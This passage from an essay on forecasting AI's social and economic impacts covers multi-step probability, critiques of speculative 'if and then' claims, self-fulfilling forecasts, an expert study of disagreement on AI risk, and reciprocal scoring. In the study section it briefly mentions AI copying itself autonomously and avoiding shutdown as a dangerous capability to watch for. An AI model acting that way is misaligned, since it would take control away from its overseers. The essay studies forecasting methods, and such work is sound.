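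The steps of a real story are rarely independent, though. Clerks are more likely to lose their jobs if firms have already adopted the agent. There may also be other routes to the same result, since ministers might hand decisions to AI just to make them faster. This table shows how much these details matter:

| Assumption | Probability of the result |
|---|---|
| Five independent steps, each 80% likely | 33% |
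| First step 80% likely, each later step 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened | 65% |
| Five steps, each 80% likely, that all happen or all fail together | 80% |
| Two independent routes, each with five independent steps | 55% |
| Two such routes that share their first two steps | 49% |

The whole story can also be less than 33 percent likely. If exactly one of the five steps always fails, and each is equally likely to be the one, every step is 80 percent likely but the story never comes true. Critics who multiply the probabilities therefore have to show that the steps are close to independent and that there is no other route to the outcome. Believers have to justify any assumption that other routes exist. Armstrong and Sotala note that AI would be easier to predict if several insights could each lead to it, but that people need good grounds for assuming this.

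The probability of each step may itself be very uncertain. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent but warned that averages are misleading when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. If a step's probability is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100 percent, the average is 37 percent, but the true probability is 10 percent or less in two of the three cases. Someone who has to make a single bet should still use the average, but with such a wide spread, finding out which case is true before betting may be very valuable.

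### Possible futures treated as facts

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objects to "if and then" statements, which begin with something that might become possible and end with a consequence that people must deal with now. Such statements can make even an improbable story seem urgent. Nordmann writes mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but one of his examples is the claim that if machines gain more and more agency, we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible. By the end of the sentence, the possibility is being treated as a fact. Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource, and thinks these statements divert it from technologies that are already changing people's lives. He contrasts them with the debate on global warming, in which people first asked whether the trend was real.

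The main reply is that ignoring a possible future is also a judgement about it. Nordmann quotes Nick Bostrom's version of this reply, that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann rejects this reasoning because it would make us take seriously anything that nobody can prove impossible. He compares it to creationists' demand for equal treatment unless biologists can prove evolution beyond doubt.

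Nordmann is right that "not impossible" is too low a standard, since almost every future meets it. But a ministry that trains clerks for thirty-year careers is assuming that AI won't replace them, whether or not anyone has discussed it. Nordmann called the future in Bostrom's example "incredible", but many experts now expect AGI by about 2050, and some forecasters expect it much sooner. Those forecasts don't justify preparing for everything on Nordmann's list, which also includes extending human life indefinitely.

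His point about attention is harder to assess because he gives examples of how people argue but doesn't measure what they neglect. The philosopher Grunwald takes a middle position, accepting speculation about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. For AI, anyone who uses the "then" to justify a policy would also have to state the evidence for the "if".

### Forecasts that change the outcome

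In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals, a trend that became known as Moore's law. Sarma and colleagues recount how the chip industry turned it into a target. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped firms, investors and governments coordinate their plans. Firms also expected to fall behind their competitors if they didn't keep up with the trend. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The influence of a forecast on the thing it forecasts is called reflexivity.

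Reflexivity, where a forecast influences its own outcome, makes scores harder to interpret. Forecasters who extended Moore's law in the 1990s did well partly because thousands of engineers were working to keep the trend going. The forecast was still informative, since the engineers could have failed. But its success is weak evidence that extending a trend would work for something nobody is trying to steer, such as the number of clerks who lose their jobs.

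Warnings have the opposite problem, because people may act on them and prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that AI will displace half of a country's clerks by 2030. The government responds with new rules and retraining, and only a tenth of the clerks lose their jobs. The forecaster gets a very poor score, even if half the clerks would have lost their jobs without the response. A separate forecast for each possible policy would be fairer, but as with the economists' policy forecasts, only the forecast for the adopted policy could be scored.

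Forecasts may already influence AI development. Forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent, which can speed up development, while METR's time horizon chart has helped prompt calls for a slowdown that would break the trend the chart shows. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Forecasters could avoid influencing events by keeping their forecasts secret until the outcome is clear, but then nobody could use them to plan.

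### Looking for near-term questions that would change minds

People who disagree about the distant future might still agree on what evidence by 2030 would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 in a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

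The participants read, debated and revised their forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Part of this small convergence came from events outside the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

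One of the best near-term questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The concerned group would be less worried if years passed without one. A typical pair of participants gave estimates 22.7 percentage points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce this gap to 21.5 points on average, or by about 5 percent.

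Several questions together might close more of the gap than one. Ten unrelated questions that each closed 5 percent of what remained would close about 40 percent in total. But the researchers don't know how closely the questions are related, and an AI that could avoid shutdown would probably change the answers to several at once.

Both groups expected AI to surpass people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not strongly divide the groups, so better data on time horizons or payrolls would do little to settle this dispute.

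Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, so people who disagree less might converge more. The method may also work better for intermediate-range impacts, because events in 2030 should be more informative about 2035 than about 2100. Researchers would still have to show this, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between short-run accuracy and long-run views in the 2022 tournament.

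### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

If no outcome will be available, researchers can score people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good forecasting records into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. Anyone who expects the other group to work hard and report honestly should also work hard, because the best way to predict that group's median is then to estimate the truth.

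In an experiment on questions with known answers, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on the outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with no incentive to be accurate. The researchers then asked superforecasters how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Each question specified that the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Asking only how many people would die if the government mandated masks would have been misleading, because governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying. The same wording would suit questions about AI policy, since governments are also more likely to restrict AI when it looks dangerous.

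But people can agree without being right. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A quick search suggests 100 million, while careful modelling would suggest 500 million. If all three submit 100 million, they all win, and anyone who did the modelling and reported the result would lose the prize for everyone. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster who always works hard can prevent this, provided the others know one exists and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

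That condition is doubtful for long-range claims about AI, because participants in both the 2022 tournament and the study of 22 people worked hard and still disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor add that later forecasters can start from a tournament's published median estimates.

Reciprocal scoring can also penalise forecasters for being right. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI very unlikely to reach gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. If the organisers had scored that question reciprocally, a superforecaster who correctly thought it likely would have expected a better score by hiding that view and reporting a low probability. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method to judge explanations and the value of questions, as well as long-range scenarios. They acknowledge that the gains in information may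 be modest and limited to plans one to five years ahead. That period would still cover many decisions about intermediate-range impacts.

### What speculation can support

Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as anything that narrows what we expect of the future. A claim can do this without giving a date or a probability.

Showing that something is possible requires only one coherent path to it, with evidence that each step is feasible. Nordmann points out that people often confuse what the laws of nature allow with what anyone can build. An AI that drafts court judgments is something people can build, because they already use AI for legal drafting. This is enough to justify asking who would be responsible for its mistakes, but not to conclude that courts will adopt it.

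Researchers can test parts of some conditional claims before the conditions are met. Armstrong and Sotala cite Hanson's 1994 claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. Nobody can check the whole claim until such AI exists, but researchers can test its mechanism on a smaller scale now, for example by tracking call-centre employment as chatbots get cheaper. If the mechanism fails there, they have a reason to doubt the larger claim.

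Some bounds hold even when the probabilities are unreliable. A story can't be more likely than its least likely step, however the steps depend on one another. The bottleneck argument gives a limit on how far output can grow while some essential tasks still need people. But people can read too much into a bound. The researcher Bruce Edmonds argued in 2008 that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. As Armstrong and Sotala explain, this leaves room for superhuman AI, because it doesn't rule out a machine that outperforms people in every situation any person will ever encounter.

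Speculation can also produce a list of what to watch, which planners can use without agreeing on any probabilities. The most useful items are those for which rival theories make different predictions, and researchers should write down those predictions before the results arrive. For the clerk with ten tasks, the list would include employment in occupations where AI can already do every task. It wouldn't include total clerical employment while AI can do only six of the ten, because both theories predict that employment will hold steady in that case.
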